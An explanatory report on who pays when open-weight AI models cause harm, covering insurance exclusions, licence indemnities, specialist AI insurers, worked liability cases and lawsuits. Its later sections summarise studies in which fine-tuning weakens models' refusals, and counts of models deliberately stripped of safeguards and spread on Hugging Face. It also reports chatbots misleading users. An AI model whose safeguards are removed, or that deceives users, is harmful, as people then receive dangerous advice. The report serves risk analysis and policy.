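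### How many insurers have adopted these terms

Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The records cover 49 states and the District of Columbia, and nearly all concern types of policy that small businesses commonly buy, including general liability.

*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG as having filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. The headline may well be right, but the filings don't prove that thousands of policies carry the exclusion, because the number of filing records is not the number of insurers or policies. Forty insurers that each filed for two kinds of policy in fifty places would produce 4,000 records.

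State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to reporting by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approval lets an insurer use the wording but doesn't require it to. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

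The filings also leave out part of the market, because surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks under lighter regulation, generally don't have to file their forms. Some of them introduced AI exclusions before ISO did. Testudo's co-founder expected 95% of insurers to adopt the ISO exclusions immediately, but that is a prediction rather than a count, and Testudo sells the replacement cover. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive to customers, and that some insurers may prefer to charge more instead.

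Many companies may not know whether their insurance covers AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, told Hinton that most companies haven't bought AI policies (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Hinton writes that many have lost AI cover anyway. This affects their customers too. A factory might require its software supplier to carry $1 million of general liability insurance, but the certificate it receives usually shows the limit without listing every exclusion, so the factory should ask for the endorsements themselves.

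### Whether insurance covers a promised indemnity

The standard general liability form excludes injury or damage that a company must pay for because it took on someone else's liability in a contract. The exclusion has two exceptions: liability the company would have had without the contract, and liability it assumed in an "insured contract". An insured contract includes any contract related to the company's business in which it assumes another party's tort liability (liability the law imposes without a contract, such as for negligence) for injury or damage to a third person. The second exception applies only if the injury or damage happens after the parties made the contract.

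The Llama licence seems to fit. In the earlier bleach example, the injured visitor's lawsuit cost the hardware retailer $250,000 and Meta $350,000 ($200,000 in damages and $150,000 in legal costs). Meta demanded its $350,000 from the retailer. Assume that the indemnity is enforceable and that the retailer has a $1 million policy with no deductible.

| Retailer's general liability policy | Its own $250,000 | Meta's $350,000 |
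|---|---|---|
| Standard form | Covered | $200,000 covered; $150,000 in legal costs open to dispute |
| "Insured contract" limited to injuries the retailer at least partly caused | Covered | Same, because the retailer was partly at fault |
| No general "insured contract" exception | Covered | Not covered |
| Any of the above with CG 40 47 | Not covered | Not covered |

The insurer could dispute the legal costs because the standard form pays the other party's costs only if the company assumed them in the same contract, and Meta's clause doesn't mention legal defence. But California law adds a duty to defend to an indemnity by default, so the retailer has a decent argument for coverage.

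The second row would be very different if the court had blamed Meta alone, because the retailer wouldn't have caused any of the injury and its insurer could refuse to pay any of Meta's costs. Insurers commonly sell both of the narrower versions, so a company can't assume it has the standard wording.

The insurer's interests may help the retailer here. Under *Rossmoor*, a general indemnity may not cover Meta's active negligence, and an insurer facing a $350,000 bill has a strong incentive to argue this. If the argument succeeds, neither the insurer nor the retailer owes Meta anything.

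Insurance is much less likely to cover copyright claims. If a novelist sues Meta over a consultancy's distribution of a Llama model and Meta demands an indemnity, the "insured contract" exception doesn't apply because there is no bodily injury or property damage. Coverage B also excludes liability assumed by contract, and it has no such exception. Technology E&O policies usually exclude assumed liability too. Some of them do cover a promise to protect customers from infringement claims, but that wouldn't extend to Meta, which is the consultancy's supplier.

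Insurance may also fail to cover an indemnity to NVIDIA. Suppose the security company removes the safeguards from Nemotron 3 Super, and a test attack escapes and corrupts a stranger's files. The stranger sues NVIDIA, which seeks indemnity from the security company. General liability insurance won't pay, because electronic data isn't tangible property under the standard form. A cyber or technology E&O policy might cover what the security company would owe the stranger for its own carelessness even without the indemnity. It is much less likely to cover NVIDIA's legal bill, which the security company owes only under the licence. The simplest protection is to choose a model whose licence doesn't require the licensee to indemnify the developer, such as one of NVIDIA's newer releases under OpenMDW.

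### Policies sold for AI risk

A small group of insurers now sells the cover that others are removing. Several of them are agencies that design and issue policies, while larger insurers fund the claims.

Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025, with backing from Chaucer and Axis Capital, and raised the maximum limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla's public materials describe cover for model errors and AI agent failures. The policy requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

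The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertises up to $50 million in coverage for AI agents and ties that coverage to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Leung and colleagues, the losses it advertises covering include false answers, infringement and data leaks. The audit doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe, but it gives the insurer a basis for pricing the policy.

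aiSure, which Munich Re has sold since 2018, insures a company's guarantee to its customer that a model will perform at a certain level. Suppose a software company promises that its claim-sorting tool will be right 95% of the time and agrees to pay $10,000 for each percentage point below that. If new kinds of claims reduce accuracy to 91%, the company pays the customer $40,000 and Munich Re reimburses the company. This coverage suits a measurable decline in quality, but it wouldn't pay the burned driver, who has no guarantee.

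Testudo's policy, which it began selling in January 2026, is closer to a replacement for the cover that CG 40 47 removes. It includes bodily injury, property damage, defamation, infringement, financial loss and disclosure of data through AI output. The policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims made while it is in force. A company that cancels in 2027 would normally have no cover if a publisher sues in 2028 over text from 2026, unless the company bought an extension.

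Testudo's plans before its launch also give the clearest public sign of how a specialist insurer may treat modified models. It did not plan to insure developers and vendors that customise or modify a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) for a particular system or application, so it would have refused a consultancy that fine-tunes Llama for banks. It is less clear whether it would have insured a bank that fine-tunes Llama for its own staff, since the bank isn't a vendor but might count as a developer. Testudo may have changed its position since then.

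Insurers rarely publish the full wording of these policies, so outsiders can't tell how most of them treat self-hosting, fine-tuning or stripped models. A buyer should ask whether the policy names a particular version of the model and which changes the buyer must report. If an auditor tests an agent in March and the company replaces its model in June, the audit no longer describes the system in use. The insurer would probably want another test, and might refuse a claim if nobody told it about the change.

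The lack of policy wordings also weakens the available statistics. Leung and colleagues coded 52.7% of insurers' visible positions on threats as cover, but they treat that figure as an upper limit because it rests largely on marketing descriptions. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, the gradual decline that aiSure insures, but the incident records contained no cases of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Companies may not publicise drift, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that insurers are starting with what they can measure.

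### Why one widely used model worries insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total typically differs from that by only about $10 million (the standard deviation), so the insurer can charge each company $13,000, collect $130 million and rarely lose money.

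Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same base model, and the 1% is the chance that one fault in it harms them all. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Covering that $10 billion would take about 77 years of premiums.

Even a weak correlation between policies can make an insurer's total losses much more variable. With *n* policies, a yearly chance *p* of a loss *L* on each, and a correlation *ρ* between any two policies, the standard deviation of total losses is *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)). In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about $10 million to $100 million.

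A fault in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries at once, so insurers get less protection than usual from spreading their policies among them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon calls these losses "aggregated, systemic, correlated" in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers insurers for this combined risk.

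Some in the industry questioned the warnings in the report by Kalinich and several co-authors, because AIUC profits from demand for specialist cover. Their doubts have some merit, since no failure of a base model has yet caused an insurance crisis. Companies also use the same model for different tasks behind different filters, so one fault wouldn't harm all of them equally.

A bad update to a hosted model can reach every customer overnight, while a company that hosts an open-weight model itself keeps its old copy until it chooses to replace it. But a fault in the released weights stays in every copy. The VentureBeat survey found that some companies can't say which of their models are open-weight, so their answers on insurance applications might be unreliable, and insurers may not know how exposed they are.

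### Proposals for a working market

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026) proposes four policies to build a strong American market for AI insurance. Other writers have discussed a government backstop for extreme losses and independent verification of AI systems.

The closest precedent for a backstop is the federal terrorism insurance programme. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, many restricted terrorism cover until the government agreed to share extreme losses. Private insurers pay first, and the government pays most of what remains above a threshold. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that if total insured losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through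 surcharges on later premiums.

Leung and colleagues rate a backstop as the best structure for extreme losses but also the one most likely to encourage carelessness, so insurers and their customers would need to keep a substantial share of the risk. Leung and colleagues also doubt that politicians will act before a disaster. Deciding which losses qualify would be difficult too. The government can certify an attack as terrorism, but a fault in open weights might lead to thousands of separate claims over several years, involving versions fine-tuned by different companies.

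Under American nuclear law, each plant operator buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all operators contribute to a shared second layer. Reddy has suggested a similar government backstop for AI, with rules aimed at whole companies rather than individual models. That could work for a few large developers and hosts, but it would be hard to apply to everyone who downloads a model, because nobody has a list of those users.

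Independent verification would give insurers better evidence for setting prices, but the usual objection is that developers could choose their own verifiers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this creates an obvious conflict of interest, and would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. This is a good answer to the conflict of interest, but it works only if insurers will sell the cover. For open-weight models, the verifier would also have examined only the version the developer released, while a hospital's insurer needs to know how the model behaves after the contractor has fine-tuned it.

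Leung and colleagues suggest a smaller reform that wouldn't need a new institution. State regulators could require insurers to tell buyers whether a policy covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Regulators could also collect claims data from insurers, since none of the AI policies in the study has a published loss record.

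## Who pays in four worked cases

A licence, a customer contract and an insurance policy each deal with only part of a loss, so it is hard to predict from any one of them who ends up paying. The four cases here trace the same $10 million through all three. The companies and figures are fictional, and the cases share these assumptions:

- The $10 million is what a court awards the victim, without legal fees.
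- The company that the victim sues is liable for the whole amount and did not cause the harm deliberately.
- Each business, apart from the model's developer or vendor, has a general liability policy that pays for injuries and an E&O policy that pays for copyright infringement. Each policy pays up to $5 million, has no deductible and doesn't mention AI.
- Every business can pay what it owes, except the software company in case D, which has only $1 million apart from its insurance.

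### Case A: a hosted proprietary model with its filters on

An online training company uses a hosted model to write course books. A publisher proves that the books copied passages from 500 of its works, and an American court awards $20,000 for each. (Copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.)

The publisher can sue the training company for publishing the copies, and could also sue the model vendor over the training data or the output. Assume the publisher sues only the training company, which kept the vendor's filters on, had no reason to suspect copying and reported the claim promptly. Under an uncapped output indemnity, such as OpenAI's or AWS's, the vendor pays the full $10 million, and the training company and its insurer pay nothing.

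If an employee had turned off the filter for copied text, the vendor could refuse to pay. The E&O insurer would then pay $5 million and the training company the other $5 million. If instead the indemnity were capped at one year's fees, the vendor would pay $200,000, the insurer $5 million and the training company $4.8 million.

If the copying were wilful, the maximum award for 500 works would rise to $75 million, and the vendor and the insurer would probably both refuse to pay any of it.

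### Case B: the same claim with downloaded weights

This time the training company runs an unmodified, Apache-licensed model on its own servers, and its books copy the same 500 works. The publisher can still sue either the company or the developer. If it sues the company, the company can't recover anything from the developer, because the licence excludes all damages. The E&O insurer pays $5 million and the company pays the other $5 million.

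If the company had bought the same weights from a seller whose uncapped output indemnity also covered installed copies, the seller would pay the $10 million. Without that indemnity, a broad AI exclusion in the company's E&O policy, like W. R. Berkley's, would leave the company with the whole loss.

The choice of model can also increase what the training company pays. Suppose the model is Llama and the publisher collects its $10 million from Meta. If a court enforces the licensee's indemnity, Meta can demand the whole sum from the training company, whose E&O policy probably excludes liability the company accepted by contract. The company would then pay $10 million, twice what it would have paid if the publisher had sued it directly.

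A self-hosting company may also be more likely to face a claim. Reed Smith points out that a hosted vendor can keep updating its copyright filters for every customer.

### Case C: fine-tuning that weakens the refusals

A company that sells swimming-pool supplies fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model on its customer emails and puts it in a help app. Some pool chlorines can explode when mixed. The original model refuses 98 out of 100 requests for help mixing them, but the fine-tuned one refuses only 70, and the company did not test for this. A user follows the app's instructions and is blinded in the explosion.

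In the United States, the user's best claim is against the pool company for negligence, since it could have retested the refusals cheaply. That claim could still fail. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes competing views on how, or even whether, liability standards should apply to AI tools. The company might also rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but that defence looks weak because the company's own model wrote the answer. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, covers a similar dispute in which Meta failed to have claims over scam advertisements dismissed because its AI tools had plausibly written some of the fraudulent text. That early ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead.

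The user could also sue the developer, arguing that the model's refusals were too fragile. The developer would answer that the original model gave 2 dangerous answers in every 100 and the fine-tuned one gives 30, so fine-tuning caused about 93% of the fine-tuned model's dangerous answers. If the jury accepts this and clears the developer, the general liability insurer and the pool company each pay $5 million. If the policy included CG 40 47, the ISO exclusion for generative AI, the pool company would pay all $10 million.

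If the user instead lives in France, and both the app and the weights reached the EU market in 2027, the new Product Liability Directive applies to both, and the user doesn't have to prove carelessness. (A French court would probably award less for the same injury, but the comparison keeps the $10 million.) The pool company is liable as the manufacturer of the app. The developer can also be liable for the full amount if it released the weights commercially and they were already defective. Its liability here rests on the assumption that the court treats the fragile refusals as a defect in the original weights. This is the shakiest assumption in the four cases, since courts have not yet applied the Directive to any product.

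If the pool company can pay in full, the result may be the same in both places. The French user can collect everything from the company and its insurer, and the Apache licence may stop the company from claiming a share back from the developer. But if the company has only $1 million apart from its insurance, the American user collects only $6 million, while the French user can collect the other $4 million from the developer.

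The app's terms of use could make an even bigger difference. If the American user had clicked to accept a liability waiver and the court enforced it, which depends heavily on the state, the user would bear the whole loss. Under the Directive, the waiver would not affect the French user's claim.

### Case D: a stripped model of unknown origin

A software company uses a model from a public repository to build an AI fitness coach for gyms. It doesn't check where the file came from, and a stranger has altered the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A member of a gym chain asks the coach about a banned slimming drug, follows its advice and dies. The member's family sues the gym chain and wins $10 million.

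The family could also have sued the software company. The other possible defendants are less promising. The stranger is probably anonymous, and in New York the *Robinson* rule would give the original developer a good defence to most claims.

If the software company promised the gym chain an uncapped indemnity for injury claims, the software company's insurer pays $5 million and the company pays its last $1 million. The gym chain's insurer pays the remaining $4 million, so the gym chain pays nothing. The software company can't pass on its share, because it has no contract with the original developer beyond a disclaimer and doesn't know who removed the refusals.

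The software company could also lose its insurance because of the missing check. If it told its insurer that it vetted every model it used, the insurer could try to cancel the policy because that statement was false. The software company would still pay $1 million, but the gym chain's insurer would pay its full $5 million and the gym chain would pay $4 million itself.

An indemnity also has to cover the kind of loss that occurs. Stradling's *Your Company Uses And Trains AI Tools* advises companies that put Llama or another open-source model into a customer-facing product to get a broad intellectual property indemnity from their vendor. That advice is sensible, but an intellectual property indemnity alone would not cover the gym chain for a death.

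### The results

| Case | Who pays the $10 million | One changed fact | Who pays then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hosted model, filters on | Model vendor $10 million | The company turned off the filter for copied text | Insurer $5 million, company $5 million |
| B: unmodified weights, self-hosted | Insurer $5 million, company $5 million | The company bought the same weights with an uncapped indemnity | Seller $10 million |
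| C: fine-tuned weights, American user | Insurer $5 million, company $5 million | The company has only $1 million of its own | Insurer $5 million, company $1 million, user left with $4 million |
| C: fine-tuned weights, French user | Insurer $5 million, company $5 million | The company has only $1 million of its own | Insurer $5 million, company $1 million, developer $4 million |
| D: stripped model, customer sued | Software company's insurer $5 million, software company $1 million, gym chain's insurer $4 million | Both general liability policies exclude generative AI | Software company $1 million, gym chain $9 million |

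The developer of the open weights pays only in the French version of case C, and only if the pool company runs out of money. The insurance assumption is probably optimistic, because insurers have already filed many exclusions for generative AI.

### What real disputes have decided

No court is known to have ruled on who pays when a company modifies an open-weight model and that model causes harm. Most of the similar pending suits concern Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from Stability AI.

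The most useful ruling for case B is *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). A group of artists sued Stability and other companies, including the art site DeviantArt, which had trained no model but had built Stable Diffusion into a service called DreamUp. DeviantArt argued that if this made it liable, the millions of others who had downloaded the model would be liable too. The court dismissed the copyright claim in 2023 but let a revised version proceed in 2024, because the artists now alleged in more detail that the weights contain their works in some form. DeviantArt cited a study in which 350,000 training images yielded only 109 near-copies (about 0.03%), but the judge left that evidence for a later stage.

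If the artists' theory succeeds, the training company in case B could be liable just for copying the weights onto its servers, even if its course books copied nothing. European trial courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of its training data. In November 2025, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In the United States, *Andersen* has no trial date, and PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives September 29, 2027 as the date of its next major hearing.

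EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) targets several links of the chain at once: Stability, DeviantArt, the AI company Runway and Hugging Face. EVOX licenses photographs of cars and claims that 103,957 of them were used to train Stable Diffusion. The claim against Hugging Face concerns a dataset on its site containing 225 of the photographs, so it won't necessarily settle whether a repository is liable for the models it hosts. DeviantArt again argues that it only used a model somebody else had trained. The hearing on that argument is due on January 11, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

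Suing the developer for its users' copying may have become harder since *Andersen*. In that case, the court allowed a claim that Stability had induced users to infringe, partly because its chief executive had described a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" the training images. But in March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement, and Stability now relies on that ruling against EVOX. How far the ruling protects AI companies is in dispute. In a separate suit against the image company Midjourney, film studios argue that they can still sue a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). If courts accept Stability's reading, the publisher in case B will have more reason to sue the training company.

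The closest injury case is a class action in California. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that three Tennessee teenagers added Stability as a defendant in July. They allege that someone used an app relying on its models to turn their photographs into sexual images. Their claims include negligence and defective design. They argue that Stability had restricted an earlier version of Stable Diffusion and then chose to weaken the restrictions. This could help them if they have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, because they can point to the earlier version. Stability replies that it has robust safeguards and takes safety seriously.

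The proposed class covers people harmed through any app built on Stability's models, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the plaintiffs. If a court accepted the class, Stability could have to answer for many companies' apps in a single case. The court would still have to decide whether changes the app operators made reduce Stability's responsibility.

Other plaintiffs have sued the companies that run such apps. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) sued the operators of websites that use open-source image models to "undress" women and girls in photographs. An Arizona complaint filed by Perez Law Group names an app called CreatorCore and the host of its model. It also lists the "unknown generative AI model" as a John Doe, a placeholder for a defendant whose name the plaintiff doesn't know. A court can't collect damages from a model, but the complaint shows how little an injured person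 may know about where the weights came from, as in case D.

In a related copyright case in 2024, China's Hangzhou Internet Court held an image platform liable for contributing to infringement after a user trained a small add-on model on pictures of the superhero Ultraman and shared it on the platform. Because the user had done the fine-tuning, the case concerned the platform's duty to police what its users upload.

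Cases about deployed chatbots show more clearly whom the customer can sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier.

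Product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI survived an early challenge in *Garcia*. The company and Google have since reached several settlements over harm to users, according to Jones Walker, but these don't establish who is liable. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that Character.AI's chief executive told Wired the company increasingly relies on models such as DeepSeek and Llama, so future suits against it may well involve open weights. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. But the state is asking for an order to stop chatbots from posing as medical professionals, as Dechert explains, which wouldn't settle how a deploying company and a developer share the cost of an injury.

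## Whether deploying companies have reason to keep safeguards

Contracts that leave the deploying company with the whole loss could be good for safety. The company decides whether to run a filter or retest a fine-tuned model. If it also pays for every injury, it should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer's disclaimer strengthens this incentive because the company can't expect anyone else to share the loss.

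This is a good argument for a company that expects to pay, can afford to, and knows how its model behaves, but many companies don't meet all three conditions.

### What a safeguard is worth to one company

Suppose a company runs a medical help line on downloaded weights. A filter costs it $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million injury from 2% to 0.5%. The filter prevents $150,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. But a company that looks only at its own expected costs keeps the filter only if

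*c* < *q* × *Δp* × min(*H*, *A*)

Here *c* is the safeguard's yearly cost, *q* is the chance that the company is held liable for the harm if it happens, *Δp* is the fall in the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *A* is the company's assets. (In the marketing agency example, *q* meant something else.) The formula uses the smaller of *H* and *A* because a company can't lose more than it has.

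| The company's position | What the filter saves it each year | Does it keep the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to be liable, ample assets | $150,000 | Yes |
| Certain to be liable, $2 million in assets | $30,000 | No |
| Even chance of being liable, ample assets | $75,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium ignores the filter | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, premium falls with the risk | $150,000 | Yes |

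The filter pays for itself only if the company has about $6.7 million in assets when liability is certain, or at least a two-in-three chance of being liable when its assets are ample. A law that made the developer pay half of every award would cut the company's saving from the filter to $75,000, and the company would drop it. The disclaimer therefore protects the public in the narrow sense that it gives the company a reason to keep the filter, although it may also affect how carefully the developer builds the model.

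The formula assumes that a court is equally likely to hold the company liable with or without the filter. Under a negligence rule, running the filter may be enough to show reasonable care. The filter then saves the company its entire expected liability, which is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. With an even chance of liability, the saving is $100,000, which equals the filter's cost. The company with $2 million in assets still saves only $40,000, so even under a negligence rule the filter costs it more than it saves.

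### Insurance and moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If an insurer covers the full $10 million and charges the same premium whatever the company does, the company saves nothing by keeping the filter. A $500,000 deductible restores a little of the incentive, since 1.5% of $500,000 is $7,500 a year.

An insurer that can check for the filter can give the company a financial reason to keep it. Before expenses and profit, the insurer would charge $200,000 a year without the filter and $50,000 with it. The company would then spend $100,000 on the filter to save $150,000 in premiums.

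However, the company with $2 million in assets wouldn't choose to buy this policy. Running the filter and insuring would cost it $150,000 a year. Doing neither would leave it with a 2% chance of losing its $2 million, an expected loss of $40,000. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell described how companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and have too little reason to insure. A customer or a law can require the insurance, but this improves safety only if the premium depends on the company's precautions.

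### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. A hospital group or a bank seldom is, but a start-up with ten employees probably is. A large company can also put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little.

A liability cap can have the same effect on a rich company. If a software company's customer contract caps its liability at $200,000, and the only possible loss is the customer's own, a filter that cuts the annual risk of that loss by 1.5 percentage points saves the software company an average of $3,000 a year. The customer bears the rest of the loss but usually can't install a filter in the software company's product. It could require one in the contract if it knows to ask. The cap doesn't bind injured outsiders, so it weakens the incentive to keep safeguards much less when the risk is physical injury.

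The judgment-proof problem is therefore serious for small vendors and for financial losses under capped contracts, but it applies poorly to a large company whose own product might injure someone.

### Harm that nobody traces

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that accountability weakens each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model.

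Long chains may be less common than this suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. But one popular download can end up in thousands of products.

The victim rarely needs to trace the whole chain. A patient knows which hospital treated them, and a customer knows whose app gave the advice. The chain matters more to a deploying company that wants to recover its loss from the modifier. Some victims can't identify even the deploying company. Examples are a job applicant who never learns that a model ranked the applications and someone cheated by an anonymous caller.

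The value of *q* also depends on whether victims who can identify the company sue and win. Suppose 90% of victims can identify the company, 70% of those sue, and 60% of those win. Then *q* is about 0.38, and the $100,000 filter saves even a rich company only about $57,000. These percentages are invented, but the law on AI injuries is unsettled enough that a company could reasonably expect to win some cases.

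### Weakened refusals that the company hasn't noticed

A company that believes its fine-tuning left the refusals intact will see no benefit in testing or repairing them. It sets *Δp* to zero in the formula, so its decision would not change even if liability were certain and unlimited.

*SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors produced a useful clinical assistant. But the share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and from 96.0% to 81.5% on another. Its score on medical questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

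Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakens a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. In every case the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original did. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the compliance rate between 73% and 82%. The researchers think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the problem, which is plausible, but they didn't survey any.

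The best contrary evidence comes from the same institute, Canada's National Research Council. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Only the smallest model, with about one billion weights, became more harmful on average. The two largest, with eight billion each, were about as harmful as before, and the fourth became safer.

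Whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe also depended on the test. One Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. Models trained to answer with a single letter or word answered dangerous questions the same way, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Some of the safety losses in other studies could be similar scoring errors.

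Studies of medical models show the same disagreement. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. A medical model from the UltraMedical family, built on Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, but another medical version did so for only 4.8%. The study compared published models and did no fine-tuning, so differences other than the medical data may explain part of the gap. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), however, found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while three other medical families were less safe.

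Bigger models aren't reliably more robust either. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen models they were built from. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning can also do damage that refusal tests won't detect. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medically fine-tuned model made biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for its base model. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but biased judgments are the type of fault that leads to discrimination claims.

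Together, these studies make it likely that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, especially in small models, but a company can't use them to predict what will happen to its own model, so it has to test the finished version. Many companies also start from a model that someone else has fine-tuned, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that they may reuse it without repeating the original safety training. The original developer's published test results then describe a different model from the one in use.

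### What it costs to put the safeguards back

Repairs can take very little computing time. One method in *SafeTune* took 2.9 seconds and raised the clinical assistant's refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%, with almost no loss of medical accuracy. But applying a repair at full strength without calibrating it cut refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%. Most of the cost is therefore likely to be skilled staff and repeated testing.

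A filter also has a running cost because it blocks some legitimate questions. Li and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3-1B, a free filter from Meta, caught 98.6% of the dangerous medical questions but also blocked 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. If the help line gets 200,000 legitimate questions a year and each wrongly blocked one takes $5 of staff time, the filter costs $74,000 a year. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary questions, which would cost $2,000 a year, but it missed more than half of the dangerous ones. The ordinary questions came from medical licensing exams, so the rates for real patients may differ. A company that expects to pay for little of the harm will find OpenAI's tool attractive.

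### Models that people have stripped on purpose

Some users don't want any safeguards, and they have many models to choose from. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models stripped of safeguards among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The stripped models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular had 2.6 million, so the typical stripped model probably has far fewer than the average.

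10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original releases of models stripped of their safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, which stay available when a site removes the original. Other counts rely on the labels that uploaders choose. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 models of the most common stripped type on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, using a slightly wider set of labels. The totals differ because some include copies or unlabelled models, but the numbers are growing.

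Download figures are less reliable. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the creator of one tool for removing guardrails said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. That figure is self-reported, and Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user. One person may download the same model again for every new machine, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). In the same study's tests, 20 modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones, so the label on modified models is usually accurate.

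Finding out how many businesses use these models is much harder. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended a stripped model, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The purpose of the rest was ambiguous. An AI model classified the projects, no human checked its classifications, and the search couldn't cover companies' private code. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers found hundreds of running copies of open models with their guardrails removed, but these could belong to companies or hobbyists.

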